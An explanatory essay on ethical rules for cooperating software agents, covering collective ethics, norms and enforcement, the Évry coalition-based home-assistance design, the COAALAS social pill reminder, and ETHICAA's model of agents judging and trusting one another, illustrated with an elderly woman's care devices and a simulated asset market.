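# Ethical rules for cooperating agents in multi-agent systems

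## What it means to give ethical rules to a group of agents

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make programs and robots act within moral limits. Most of its early work dealt with one machine at a time. Many machines in hospitals, in homes and on roads now exchange data and act together, and a moral rule that makes sense for one of them may have no clear meaning for the group.

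Suppose an eighty-year-old woman lives alone with three devices. A pill dispenser releases her tablets and logs which ones she takes. A care robot fetches things and helps her out of her chair. A messaging service sends notices to her daughter, nurse and doctor. She and her family agree on one rule for all three: respect her privacy unless she is in danger. Most people would accept that rule, but none of the devices is mentioned in it.

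Somebody therefore has to divide the rule among the devices. One day the dispenser's log shows two missed evening doses, and the robot's camera shows the woman still in bed at noon. Neither fact alone is an emergency, but together they might be. The dispenser and the robot hold the evidence for making an exception to the rule, but only the messaging service can call anyone. To combine this evidence, the devices must exchange exactly the kind of information that the rule protects.

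Suppose the messaging service breaks the rule because a careless default setting copies the daughter in on every notice. The dispenser and the robot still follow the rule, but the woman has no privacy left. They could stop passing data to the service, but then she would lose the alarm call as well.

The devices may also have different rules from the start. The pharmacy that supplies the dispenser has set it to report any two missed doses to the doctor, while the robot's maker has set the robot to block any report about a patient without the patient's consent. Both settings are defensible, but the devices cannot follow both at noon.

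Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2015) describe a similar case in *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*. A program monitors a diabetic patient and reports to a remote physician. The patient tells the program that he or she wants to eat sweets for once, and the program must decide whether to report this, lie for the patient, or lie and warn the patient. The paper, which comes from the French research project ETHICAA on ethics and autonomous agents, lists four places where such conflicts arise: inside one agent whose rules clash, between an agent and the principles of the system it belongs to, between an agent and a human operator or user, and among several agents, including humans.

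A machine can follow its own ethical rules and still be unable to judge the behavior of the agents around it. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Éthique collective dans les systèmes multi-agents*, give the example of an investment program that follows principles of responsible management but cannot assess whether other programs do. *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* argues more generally that proposals for ethical AI seem to assume the AI will be a single machine, and that this assumption is flawed.

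### Agents and the groups they form

*A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) quotes the textbook definition of an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Because this definition includes thermostats, most writers add that an agent pursues goals and has some autonomy. Belloni and colleagues distinguish autonomy from automation. A washing machine repeats the same steps in the same order, while a scouting robot has to adapt to ground it has no map of. By that test, a medicine dispenser that opens at eight each morning is automatic, but one that works out whether a missed dose justifies a call is an agent.

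A multi-agent system is a set of agents that interact in a shared environment and affect each other's results. Its members may build or join an organisation, which gives them roles such as "monitor" or "messenger". A coalition is a group of agents that act together, whether for one task or for longer. Boissier and colleagues use the word only for temporary groups and call long-lived ones "teams", but the broader sense is enough for most purposes. The three devices form a coalition when they work together to find out whether the woman has fallen.

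Many of the agents in this literature are BDI agents, which store beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit data. A belief is a statement about the world (the patient is in bed), a desire is a goal (the patient has taken her tablets), and an intention is the action the program has chosen (go and ask her). The program updates its beliefs from its sensors, compares them with its goals, and picks an action that is feasible according to its beliefs. This design suits ethics because a programmer can add moral rules as one more kind of data and check afterwards which of them led to an action. Cointe and colleagues leave simulated emotions out of their agents because they want to verify a decision by examining the reasoning behind it.

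### The good and the right

A moral rule states that an action or a value is good or bad in a given situation. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) give the examples "lying is evil" and "being loyal is good". They distinguish moral rules from law, which has officials, written texts and explicit penalties. A theory of the good consists of a set of moral rules and the values that support them, such as freedom, benevolence and honesty.

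To decide what to do, an agent needs both a theory of the good and ethical principles, which are procedures for choosing an action when moral rules, desires and abilities conflict. These principles make up a theory of the right. In the case of the woman in bed at noon, the theory of the good may class both exposing her private life and leaving her without help as bad, so it does not determine which action to choose. Another common example is a starving orphan who steals an apple from a supermarket. Theft is still bad under the theory of the good, but many people would say that the orphan acted acceptably, all things considered.

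Separating moral rules from ethical principles is useful in a group. Two agents can agree on every moral rule and still act differently because they apply different principles, and someone who wants to reconcile them has to know which part to change. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) keeps the two in separate models so that a designer can replace one, hold the rest constant and see what difference it makes.

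Philosophers have drawn ethical principles mainly from three traditions. In virtue ethics, an agent acts well if its conduct shows qualities such as wisdom, courage or justice. In duty-based (deontological) ethics, an act is right if it complies with the obligations and prohibitions that apply. In consequence-based ethics, an act is right if its results are good, or the best available.

Berreby and colleagues explain that the last two relate the good and the right in opposite ways. A consequentialist first defines a good state of affairs and then derives right action from it. For a deontologist the right has priority, so an act can be wrong even if it produces the most good. At noon, a consequence-based agent would weigh the harm of exposure against the chance of an untreated fall. A duty-based agent that must keep information confidential needs an exception written into that duty, such as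 "unless she is in danger", and whoever writes it still has to specify how much danger counts.

A principle can also fail to settle what an agent should do. Cointe and colleagues try out a deliberately simple principle, under which an action is ethical if the agent can do it, desires it, and has a moral rule that makes it good. An agent with that principle has no ethical action to choose when the only good action goes against its desires. They define a dilemma as a choice between two options, each supported by ethical reasons, where the agent cannot do both, and they add that a dilemma exists only relative to a given set of morals and principles. Their example is an agent that must either lie to protect someone or tell the truth and put that person at risk. On their reading, Kant's categorical imperative (act only on a rule that you could will everyone to follow) leaves the agent in a dilemma,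 while Aquinas's doctrine of double effect, which allows some harmful side effects of a good aim, favours the lie. Kant's readers may object, since he argued that the duty to tell the truth holds even then. Still, the example explains why these researchers want agents to have several principles and an order of preference among them.

### One agent's ethics and the group's

An agent's individual ethics consists of its theory of the good and its theory of the right. A collective ethics is a set of moral rules and ethical principles that guides what agents do together, whether in a short-lived coalition or a lasting organisation. There are two main ways to get a collective ethics.

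An organisation can state a group's ethical code explicitly. Cointe and colleagues imagine agents that must accept the code of medical ethics before they may read patients' data. Similarly, the care company could allow a device onto the network in the woman's home only if it accepts a confidentiality code. A newcomer can read a stated code before joining, but an agent with its own rules must either stay out or carry two sets of rules.

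Alternatively, the collective ethics can come from the members' own. In the loosest version, agents prefer partners whose ethics resemble theirs, and the collective ethics is whatever they have in common. It is unwritten, so an outsider can only infer it from behaviour. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2018) propose a more deliberate version, in which agents put forward their own norms in a formal dialogue and look for a moral theory that all of them may accept. The criteria include maximin (prefer the option under which the worst-off party does best), Pareto efficiency (no change would help one party without hurting another) and impartiality. Dissatisfied members could also copy an existing code and omit what they object to, although Cointe and colleagues note that identifying what to leave out is the hard part.

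The members of this coalition are a dispenser, a robot and a messaging service, so respect for the members seems a weak reason to merge their rules. Those rules came from a pharmacy and two firms, and a fair compromise among the three could still serve the patient poorly. Cointe and colleagues are cautious about any collective ethics that agents build as they go, and say that one should ask what sense it makes and what risks it brings in each application.

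However a group gets its code, a member may disagree with it. The 2017 article illustrates this with Robin Hood's band. Friar Tuck, who holds all theft to be wrong, joins a group that objects only to robbing the poor. The band can make his rule an exception to its code or revise the code to include it, or he can set his own ethics aside. If neither side gives way, he can restrict himself to acts that fit both codes, which in the example means giving to the poor. This last solution works because both codes permit some of the same acts. It fails when one code requires what the other forbids, as with the dispenser, which must report missed doses, and the robot, which must block the report. An organisation can sometimes avoid the clash by considering its members' ethics when it assigns roles, for instance by giving the task of calling the doctor to a device whose rules permit the call.

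### Norms, and what follows when an agent breaks one

To make the family's rule usable, someone has to turn it into norms, which are obligations, permissions or prohibitions that apply to agents or to the roles they hold. For example, the dispenser must notify the robot of a second missed dose, and the robot must then check on the patient. The messaging service may alert the nurse if the patient does not respond, and no device may send camera images out of the house. If the norms apply to roles, a new dispenser takes over the old one's duties when it arrives.

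Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, insist that norms are soft constraints. In their definition of a normative multi-agent system, agents can decide whether to follow the norms, so the system needs ways to monitor behaviour and respond to violations. They cite an older practice in software specification of ruling out illegal behaviour, which leaves the designer no way to specify what should happen if it occurs anyway. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, handles such cases with "contrary-to-duty" obligations, which take effect when an agent has broken another obligation. For example, an agent that must not let an image leave the house must tell the patient if one does.

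An agent complies when it follows the norms addressed to it. Depending on which agents comply, some norms still work when a few agents ignore them, while others fail at the first violation. Enforcement is any means of securing compliance, including blocking an action, punishing it, rewarding an alternative, or refusing to cooperate with the offender. Agents can refuse cooperation on their own if they can assess each other's conduct, as in ETHICAA's judgment model.

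*Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes regimentation, where an agent cannot break a constraint, from regulation, where it could break the constraint but chooses not to. A bank's software can make it impossible to overdraw an account, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. In the woman's home, a technician can remove the messaging service's access to the camera and so regiment that norm, but nobody can regiment what the daughter does with a message once she has it.

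Punishing a pill dispenser seems odd, but Noriega and colleagues answer that in most uses an agent merely represents a person or firm, who bears the consequences. They compare this to a business owner who has an accountant prepare a government filing and remains answerable for it. When several agents are involved, it is harder to say which person or firm should answer. In *Ethics and autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) define responsibility as a judgment based on several factors, including an agent's causal contribution, its awareness of bad consequences and its intent. In the case of the copied notices, these factors do not all apply to the same party. The messaging service made the disclosure, the dispenser supplied the data, and the person who left the default setting in place may never have thought about this patient.

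### Where a rule can sit

A designer can build a rule into an agent by working out in advance which situations the agent may meet and fixing the response to each, as with military rules of engagement in an armed drone. Cointe and colleagues grant that this is direct and safe. But the rule exists only as program behaviour, so no other agent can read it, and nobody can measure how far two such agents differ. Rules that an agent has learned from experts' past judgments have the same problem, because the agent matches new cases to old ones and has no statement of the rule to show. Agents also have to perceive when a rule applies. Belloni and colleagues point to the principle in humanitarian law that one must distinguish combatants from civilians, which is easy to state but very hard to apply with sensors. Detecting whether someone is "in danger" is not much easier.

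A rule can instead be an explicit statement, usually in a logical language, that the agent reasons about. The agent can apply the rule, cite it as a reason, send it to another agent or compare it with that agent's rules. Merging ethics by argument depends on having such explicit rules. However, somebody has to formalise them, and an agent that can weigh a rule against its goals can also decide to break the rule.

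The rule can also be enforced from outside the agents, by an organisation or a separate program that watches what they do. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes between agents using norms to decide how to behave and monitoring and sanctioning mechanisms enforcing those norms. Outside control suits agents whose inner workings nobody in the system can inspect or change. Noriega and colleagues list this as one of the conditions that make regulation worthwhile, along with the possibility that agents are malicious or incompetent. In the home, a gateway could check every outgoing message against the patient's list of permitted recipients. It would catch the copies to the daughter, but it wouldn't help if no device sent a needed alarm.

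One rule can be implemented in more than one of these places. The dispenser is cheap, so its part of the rule will probably be built in. The robot has to interpret what it finds in the bedroom, so it needs a rule it can reason about. The messaging service belongs to another company, so the household has little choice but to check it from outside.

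## Home devices that form coalitions to help an elderly person

A group at the University of Évry, near Paris, designed a home assistance system whose devices form a new coalition for each request for help. The more urgent the request, the further the devices may intrude on the person. *Coalition-based Multi-agent Approach for Implementing Ethics* treats this balance between urgency and intrusion as the ethical side of the design and as a factor in whether people accept such a system. The work is in ambient assisted living, which uses networked devices to help elderly or sick people stay in their homes.

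The abstracts of the group's papers contain the principle but no list of agents, no thresholds and no measurements, so a worked example needs some invented numbers.

### From a request to a coalition

*Multidimensional adaptiveness in Multi-Agent Systems*, a companion paper, describes a mobile robot that cooperates with a network of communicating objects around the home. Presumably each agent represents one of these machines, such as the robot, a screen, a telephone or a sensor, and tracks what that machine can do and whether it is free.

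Coalition protocols usually begin with one agent, the initiator, that has a task it cannot do alone. The initiator announces the task, other agents reply with what they can contribute, and the initiator picks a group from those that replied. The group breaks up when the task is done. In the home of the eighty-year-old woman, the pill dispenser could be the initiator, since it can detect that she has missed her tablets but cannot ask her why.

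The ethical limit applies when the initiator picks the group. Suppose the designers score urgency from 1 to 4 and give each function of each machine an intrusion score on the same scale. A text on the bedside screen scores 1, the robot's voice at the bedroom door 2, the robot's camera 3, and contact with anyone outside the house 4. (Scoring functions makes more sense than scoring machines, because the robot is far less intrusive with its camera off.) A function *f* may then join a coalition for a request of urgency *u* only if its machine is available and

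intrusion(*f*) ≤ *u*.

Among the groups that pass this test and can do the job, the initiator takes the least intrusive. One request might develop like this:

| What has happened | Urgency | Functions that join | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She misses her evening tablets | 1 | Dispenser log, bedside screen | The screen shows a reminder |
| She misses them again the next evening and ignores the screen | 2 | Dispenser log, robot's voice | The robot drives to her door and asks if she is all right |
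| At noon she is still in her room and has not answered | 3 | Robot's voice and camera | The robot looks into the room, and the image stays in the house |
| The camera shows her on the floor | 4 | Robot's camera, messaging service | The service calls the nurse and opens a video link |

The limit is harder to apply when a device is unavailable. Suppose the robot's battery is flat when urgency reaches 2. If the house has a telephone with a score of 2, the telephone can replace the robot. Otherwise, the only working option may be a call to the nurse, which scores 4, and the designers must decide whether the system waits or exceeds the limit. In the Évry design, the degree of intrusion depends on both urgency and the availability of devices, which could mean that intrusion rises when a device is missing. Either choice is defensible, but a family would want to know which one the designers made.

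The rule is also circular, because the system must assess how urgent the situation is before it may use the camera, and the camera is often the best way to assess it. In the example, the system gets around this by treating silence as evidence of urgency. Each unanswered question raises the urgency score and so permits a closer look. This works if the woman has fallen, but if she heard the robot and wanted to be left alone, her silence still leads the system to use a camera in her bedroom.

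Silence is an even weaker sign of danger in some of the people such systems are for, because a patient with dementia may fail to answer a robot for many other reasons. IBISC's *QuoVADis Presentation generale* (2025) describes an Évry laboratory's project for people with Alzheimer's disease, in which a robot similarly cooperates with devices in the home. Its aims include helping patients find their bearings in time and place, keeping them safe when they wander or become distressed, and giving remote staff enough information to fit their intervention to the situation.

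A single intrusion score also doesn't distinguish between disturbing someone and exposing them. A loud alarm in the bedroom disturbs the woman a great deal but reveals nothing about her, while a silent camera may let a stranger see her undressed without disturbing her. The abstract of *Coalition-based Multi-agent Approach for Implementing Ethics* lists intrusion and privacy as separate constraints. The simplest way to respect both would be to give each function two scores, with a limit on each.

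Whoever sets the scores is making the moral judgments, so it matters that people can change the scores. In a later version of the Évry system, the rules for forming coalitions are explicit statements that "the user" can tune without rewriting the program. It would make a large difference whether that user is the patient, a relative or an engineer.

### The claim that ethics improved the results

The Évry researchers claim that taking ethics into account made the system more acceptable and improved its performance. Their abstract does not define acceptability or performance, and it gives no figures, number of participants or comparison system. Both effects are plausible, but the abstract does not provide enough evidence to establish them.

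Some evidence suggests that intrusion makes home devices less acceptable. The MINAmI project asked users about a pillbox that counted how often they opened it and notified a care centre if they forgot their medicine for a long time. The users found it too intrusive and objected to their doctors receiving the data. They also worried that relying on such a device could weaken people's memory and thinking. They might well have preferred a system that held back such reports until they were urgent. But to show this for the Évry system, researchers would have to let elderly people live with it both with and without the limit, and then ask them. If the designers merely judged that a less intrusive coalition must be more acceptable, their conclusion is an untested assumption.

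The claimed improvement in performance is more surprising, because a constraint normally makes a problem harder. The limit may help by shortening the search. Ten available functions can form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 groups. If the limit rules out four functions, only 2⁶ − 1 = 63 groups remain, and the agents exchange fewer messages before they settle on one. If so, the improvement has little to do with ethics, since a rule that excluded four functions at random would shorten the search just as much. A fair test would compare the ethical limit with a random one and count how often the chosen coalition helped the person.

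The companion paper *Multidimensional adaptiveness in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a system that ran on real equipment and, according to its abstract, in "real situations". The researchers were still comparing several coalition protocols. Another companion paper, *An Adaptive Multi-agent System for Ambient Assisted Living*, calls its results promising and says that they reflect the constraints of urgency and availability. This suggests that the devices followed their rules, but it doesn't show whether anyone was better off.

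### COAALAS and the social pill reminder

COAALAS, a project at the Technical University of Catalonia in Barcelona, organizes home care around people's responsibilities. In *ERCIM News* in 2011, Gómez-Sebastià, García-Gasulla and Alvarez-Napagao described it as a society of devices that are aware of their commitments and can take over each other's roles when something fails. They and two colleagues then designed a "social electronic reminder for pills", published in the proceedings of the *VII Workshop on Agents Applied in Health Care*, edited by Moreno, Cortés and colleagues (2012).

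They criticize existing pill dispensers for working in isolation. Such a dispenser will keep dispensing while the patient is away on holiday and won't react when it is about to run out. It also takes no account of the other people involved in a treatment. The new design therefore gives roles to the patient, doctor, caretaker, pharmacist, delivery company, health insurance company, electronic front door and dispenser. For example, if the doctor thinks the patient can't refill the dispenser, the delivery company must enter her home and refill it. Otherwise the company must stay out. This is also a privacy rule, but it specifies who may enter and doesn't use a score.

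Each norm in this design has three conditions, each describing a state of the world. The system starts checking the norm when its activation condition becomes true, and stops without recording a breach when its expiration condition becomes true. In between, the norm is violated as soon as its maintenance condition becomes false.

The norm for a missed dose falls on the caretaker. If the dispenser detects that the patient has not taken the day's dose, usually because she has not responded to its reminders, it sends the caretaker a message. The caretaker must then acknowledge the message, go to the patient's home, and write a short report on how he or she solved the problem. With a two-hour limit added for illustration, the norm looks like this:

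| Part of the norm | Content |
|---|---|
| Role | Caretaker |
| Activation | The dispenser has reported a missed dose |
| Maintenance | No more than two hours have passed since the report |
| Expiration | The caretaker has visited the patient and filed a report |

The missed dose only activates the norm, which is breached if two hours pass without a visit and a report. A designer could instead have obliged the patient to take the tablets, but then she would break the norm whenever she forgot, and be liable to a sanction. It seems much better to give the duty to someone who has agreed to a job.

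After a breach, the health insurance company, which organises the arrangement, can sanction whoever failed to meet a commitment and coordinate a repair, an action that brings the patient back to safety. If a caretaker never came, the repair might be to send a doctor. Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues give another case, in which a delivery person enters the house without identifying himself at the door. The company sanctions him to discourage a repeat at the next delivery, and a caregiver visits to check that everything is all right.

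The system can also reassign a role before anything goes wrong. If the delivery company is running late and the patient needs her next dose, the insurer can ask the caretaker to bring the medicine. The caretaker then temporarily takes on the delivery role, with its duties and permissions. For lonely patients, the designers suggest giving the caretaker this role permanently, so that every refill brings a visit from someone the patient knows. However, because the role includes permissions, each reassignment can also give one more person access to the patient's home.

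The norms in COAALAS are soft constraints, so the dispenser follows its expected pattern by default but may depart from it when it calculates that this benefits the patient or the group, for instance if stocks are about to run out. When agents have two plans for the same goal, they can choose the one that would violate fewer norms. Counting violations is crude because it ignores how serious each one is. Most people would prefer a plan in which the courier skips the identity check and forgets to look at the expiry date, which breaks two norms, to a plan that leaves the patient without heart medication, which breaks only one. The norms would need numerical weights, which somebody would have to choose.

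The design also has weak points on privacy. The dispenser reads the patient's calendar to hand out tablets before a trip, and her phone can report her position if the doctor considers it necessary. The agents communicate over Twitter. A message that a named woman did not take her tablets today is health information, yet the designers say that the messages contain no relevant personal information and that encryption is available if privacy becomes a concern. It is hard to see why encryption would be optional. The MINAmI users objected to much the same kind of reporting, and the 2012 paper itself discusses their objections.

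### A threshold compared with a role

A threshold like the Évry limit lets the system adjust as the level of danger changes and as devices go offline and come back, without a separate rule for each case. Its weakness is that no one in particular is at fault when nothing happens. If every device in the woman's home is switched off, no coalition forms, but no device has broken a rule, because the rule limits what a coalition may do without requiring anyone to form one.

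A norm attached to a role closes that gap, since a named party has to act and the system can detect when it doesn't. It also gives the family someone to call. But a missed vitamin and a missed dose of insulin both send the caretaker to the patient, unless the person who wrote the norms separated them. Role-based norms also need a supervisor. In the pill reminder this is the insurance company, which also helps an expert write the norms. An insurer has obvious reasons to care about the cost of visits and deliveries, so a patient might reasonably want somebody else to have a say.

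Some practical evidence supports central supervision. The 2012 paper reports on ISLA, an earlier American project that monitored residents and alerted relatives to possible falls. Its evaluators concluded that the need for coordination and central control outweighed the benefits of independent agents, which weakens the case for any system in which devices negotiate among themselves. They also found that residents tended to dislike having their every move observed, a problem for both of these designs.

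The two kinds of rule fit together fairly easily. A norm could oblige the caretaker to respond within a time that depends on urgency, and a threshold could limit which devices the caretaker may use to look in on the patient remotely. Both rules depend on what the sensors can detect. The dispenser can detect, with what its designers call an acceptable degree of certainty, whether the patient has taken out a pill, but not whether she has swallowed it. Neither rule settles whether she agreed to the monitoring, a question that applies to any software that adapts to its user. A limit on intrusion also protects her only if something checks it before each action, as runtime rules for a care robot do.

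### What became of the two systems

Both systems seem to be early designs. The pill reminder builds on a version of COAALAS that was purely theoretical, according to the paper edited by Moreno and colleagues. The reminder was to be a proof of concept built from a commercial pillbox, radio tags for the door and Raspberry Pi computers. The researchers planned to test it with disabled patients in an instrumented house. In *Situated Agents and Humans in Social Interaction for Elderly Healthcare*, Gómez-Sebastià, Moreno and colleagues later extended the idea to AVICENA, a broader project that aimed to create a partly autonomous tool for personalised care.

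In *GAAMAAA* (2019), Maddouri, Abchiche-Mimouni and colleagues followed the coalition work by automatically generating multi-agent systems for assistive use from ontologies, which are structured descriptions of the things and relations in a domain. They report that the generated systems adapted well in experiments. Neither the Évry system nor the pill reminder appears to have gone into routine use in patients' homes.

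## Agents that judge one another's conduct before they cooperate

In the Évry system, the device that starts a coalition chooses partners based on their abilities and how intrusive they are. In the Barcelona pill reminder, an insurance company monitors for breaches. Neither design lets the devices assess each other's conduct, so the care robot will keep sending information to the messaging service even if the service repeatedly copies the daughter in on private notices.

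Agents could judge one another's conduct using the ethical judgment process that Cointe and colleagues published in 2016. An agent uses this process to choose its own actions, and it can also apply it to another agent's past actions. In 2018, the ETHICAA project added a way to turn a series of these judgments into trust.

### How the process picks an action

The agent first assesses its situation, as any BDI agent does. Each action it knows has conditions and consequences, which the agent uses to list the actions that are possible (their conditions hold) and those that are desirable (the agent wants the action itself or the state the action would bring about).

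The agent needs value supports and moral rules to work out which actions are moral. A value support ties a value to an action in a given context. For example, giving money to someone supports generosity if that person is poor. A value can have several supports. Honesty is supported both by not telling people things you don't believe and by telling them what you believe when they believe something else. Moral rules assign a valuation, such as moral, amoral or immoral, to an action ("killing a human is immoral") or a value ("being honest with a liar is quite good"). The agent can judge an action moral even if it can't perform it or doesn't want to.

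Finally, the agent applies its ethical principles. In this model, a principle is a function that takes into account whether an action is possible, desirable and moral, and returns true or false. The agent ranks its principles and picks the rightful action, which is the one that satisfies the highest-ranked principle. If several actions satisfy it, the agent can break the tie by moving down the ranking.

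Cointe and colleagues illustrate this with a case based on one that Benjamin Constant put to Kant. A man is hiding in B's house. A killer asks B where the man is, and threatens to kill B as well if B doesn't cooperate. B's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and B wants no trouble with the killer. B has three principles, listed here from most to least preferred:

| B's options | Satisfy the doctrine of double effect | Avoid what a moral rule forbids | Do what a moral rule or a desire supports |
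|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie | No | No | Yes |
| Refuse to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

B refuses to answer because only refusing satisfies both of the top two principles. Without the tie-break, B would rate betraying the man as highly as refusing, which few people would accept. Lying comes last, although the same researchers elsewhere read the doctrine of double effect as favouring a lie told to protect someone. The process does not settle which reading is correct, because each principle is a function that somebody else has to write. Cointe and colleagues concede that the principles need more precise definitions.

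### Robin Hood judges Little John

They also wrote a working program in Answer Set Programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver derives what follows from stated facts and rules. Its agents can give, steal, tax, court or wait. One agent, Robin Hood, believes that Paul is poor and that Prince John and Peter are rich. He wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich. Giving supports generosity, while stealing and taxing go against it. Under his moral rule, generous acts towards the poor are moral.

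*Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) explains Robin Hood's six principles in plain words. All six require the action to be possible.

| Rank | What else the principle requires | Actions that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral, desired and in no way immoral | None |
| 2 | Moral, not desired and in no way immoral | Give to Paul |
| 3 | Desired and in no way immoral | Steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, court Marian |
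| 4 | Moral and in no way immoral | Give to Paul |
| 5 | Not unwanted and in no way immoral | All eleven actions in the program's results, including waiting and stealing from Marian |
| 6 | Desired, whatever the moral rules imply | Steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, court Marian |

Robin Hood gives to Paul, an action that fails the first principle only because he has no desire to give. If Paul were absent, three actions would tie under the third principle, and stealing from Prince John would be as right as courting Marian. The fifth principle permits even stealing from Marian, because no moral rule in the example covers theft from someone who isn't poor.

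Little John gives money to Peter. Robin Hood records this as a fact and judges Little John unethical because it doesn't match his own rightful action, which is to give to Paul. Cointe and colleagues then replace Robin Hood's beliefs with Little John's, which are that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. On those beliefs, giving to Peter is the rightful action, so Robin Hood judges Little John ethical. The two men agree about generosity and disagree only about who needs the money.

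This test is strict because Little John passes only if he does what Robin Hood would have considered best. Robin Hood would have judged him unethical for simply waiting, even though waiting breaks no moral rule. A judging agent can also use an easier test, which ignores desires and principles and checks only whether an action is on the judge's list of moral actions. An agent can therefore judge another's behavior to be moral but not rightful.

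### How much the judge knows

Cointe and colleagues define three kinds of judgment by how much the judge knows about the agent it is judging.

In a blind judgment, the judge knows only what the other agent did. It uses its own beliefs, desires, moral rules and principles for everything else, as Robin Hood did at first. Blind judgment suits agents that can't communicate or don't want to. But the judge's own desires then affect the verdict, which seems wrong. With Paul gone, Robin Hood would judge Little John ethical for courting Marian, because Robin Hood himself wants to court her. The judge's own abilities also affect the verdict. A care robot that can't send messages, and whose principles all require an action to be possible, would never find sending one rightful, so it would judge every alarm call by the messaging service unethical.

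In a partially informed judgment, the judge knows some of what lies behind the action. There are three versions:

- The judge may know the other agent's situation, meaning its beliefs, desires and available actions. This would correct the robot's mistake about the alarm call.
- It may know the other agent's moral rules and values. It can then judge an agent by the duties of its role, much as a layperson can judge a doctor by the code of medical ethics.
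- It may know the other agent's principles and their ranking. This helps an agent to predict how the other would judge it in turn.

In a fully informed judgment, the judge has enough information to reproduce the other agent's entire reasoning and check whether the agent follows its own ethics. This can catch an agent that claims to follow one code but follows another, but it is a poor test of whether the code is good. For example, Prince John would pass if he believed that taxing the poor is moral and taxed them.

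### From judgments to trust

In *Building ethical collectives* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018), each agent records what it sees another agent do over time, because a single judgment is a weak basis for cooperation. The agent judges each action as conforming or not, and uses the record to form an image, a belief about how well the other agent behaves.

A judge forms an ethical image of another agent by assessing whether each of its actions was rightful, and has only one such image of each agent. It forms a moral image by assessing the agent's actions against a chosen set of moral rules, so it can have several moral images of the same agent. For example, the robot might find the messaging service reliable on the rules about honesty but careless on the rules about privacy. Moral images seem more useful for dividing up work, since an agent can be fit for one task and unfit for another.

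To compute either image, the judge takes the weighted share of conforming actions:

share = (sum of the weights of conforming actions) ÷ (sum of the weights of all judged actions)

Suppose the robot has seen the messaging service send ten notices, eight of them to people on the patient's list. With equal weights, the share is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. The judge then converts this number into a verdict such as "improper", "neutral" or "congruent". In one example from Boissier and colleagues, "congruent" covers 0.75 to 1, so the messaging service gets that verdict.

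A trust function turns the verdict into a yes or no. Boissier and colleagues leave this function abstract, so a designer has to decide what verdict is good enough for what purpose. Once an agent trusts another, it can use that fact in its own moral rules. For instance, a designer can define responsibility so that an agent supports it only by delegating to agents it trusts. Another rule might be that it is immoral to be dishonest with an agent one trusts to be honest. (The same work also covers hedonic games, in which agents form coalitions according to which groups they prefer to join.)

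Judging is an action in this model, so an agent can have moral rules about how to judge. Boissier and colleagues give the example "It is immoral to build trust without tolerance and forgiveness" and show how to express both qualities with the numbers already in the model.

Tolerance means using a low moral threshold until the judge has seen enough actions. The threshold is the lowest valuation that still counts as conforming. Suppose a new device has taken four actions, two moral and two amoral. Its share of conforming actions is 0.5 if only moral actions conform, and 1 if amoral ones do too. A tolerant judge would start with the lower threshold and raise it after, say, twenty actions.

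Forgiveness means giving more weight to recent actions. If the latest five of the ten notices count double, the weights add up to 15. If the two bad notices were among the first five, the share is 13 ÷ 15, or about 0.87. If they were among the last five, it is 11 ÷ 15, or about 0.73, and the messaging service falls just short of congruent. This weighting makes old offences count less and new ones count more, which is probably what most people want.

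Weights can also reflect the consequences of actions, as they would need to in a home. A messaging service that sends 99 harmless reminders and then leaks one medical report has a share of 0.99 with equal weights. If the leak has a weight of 50, the share drops to 99 ÷ 149, or about 0.66. Even with weights, the formula doesn't account for the number of actions observed, so one good action out of one gives the same perfect score as a hundred out of a hundred. Boissier and colleagues suggest that an agent might consider it bad to judge on too few observations, but a designer still has to choose how many are enough.

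### A simulated asset market

To test the model, the ETHICAA researchers built a market in which programs trade currencies and company shares. A market is a suitable test because investors disagree about which investments are ethical. This one builds on earlier work by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*. The conference paper *Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems* also describes the trust model and the market.

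The market uses an order book, which stores offers to buy and sell and matches them by price. Every minute the agents receive figures on each asset, including its trading volume, its average price over the last 20 and 40 minutes, and a band of two standard deviations around the average. There are two types of trader. Zero-intelligence agents place random orders to imitate the noise of a real market, and each trades either one asset or all assets. Ethical agents use the judgment process to decide on their own trades. Their desires come from a simple strategy of buying when the 20-minute average is above the 40-minute average and selling otherwise. They do the opposite when the price leaves the band.

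The ethical agents also have beliefs about the companies whose shares they trade. One company produces nuclear power, and another makes electrical equipment and holds the FSC label, a certificate for responsible forestry. The agents' moral rule is that it is moral to act in line with the value "environment", which includes narrower values such as environmental reporting, promoting renewable energy and fighting climate change. Trading the labelled company's shares is moral because it supports environmental reporting. Trading the nuclear producer's shares is both moral and immoral because it supports the fight against climate change but goes against promoting renewable energy. An agent therefore needs its principles to decide whether to trade. One such principle permits any action that is possible, desirable and not immoral.

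Whenever a buy order matches a sell order, the agents receive a message and update their images of the two traders. All actions have equal weight. A share below 0.4 is improper, a share from 0.4 up to 0.6 is neutral, and anything higher is congruent. When the verdict reaches an agent's trust threshold, the agent starts to trust the trader.

In the reported run, three groups of ethical agents each had a different theory of the good, and one ethical agent judged all the agents. Agents with the same ethics kept similar scores, as the researchers expected. Agents that had to stay active in particular assets stayed at exactly 0 or 1, because they had either no opportunity to act morally or no opportunity to act immorally by the judge's standards. The other agents' scores slowly settled at levels that depended on their behaviour.

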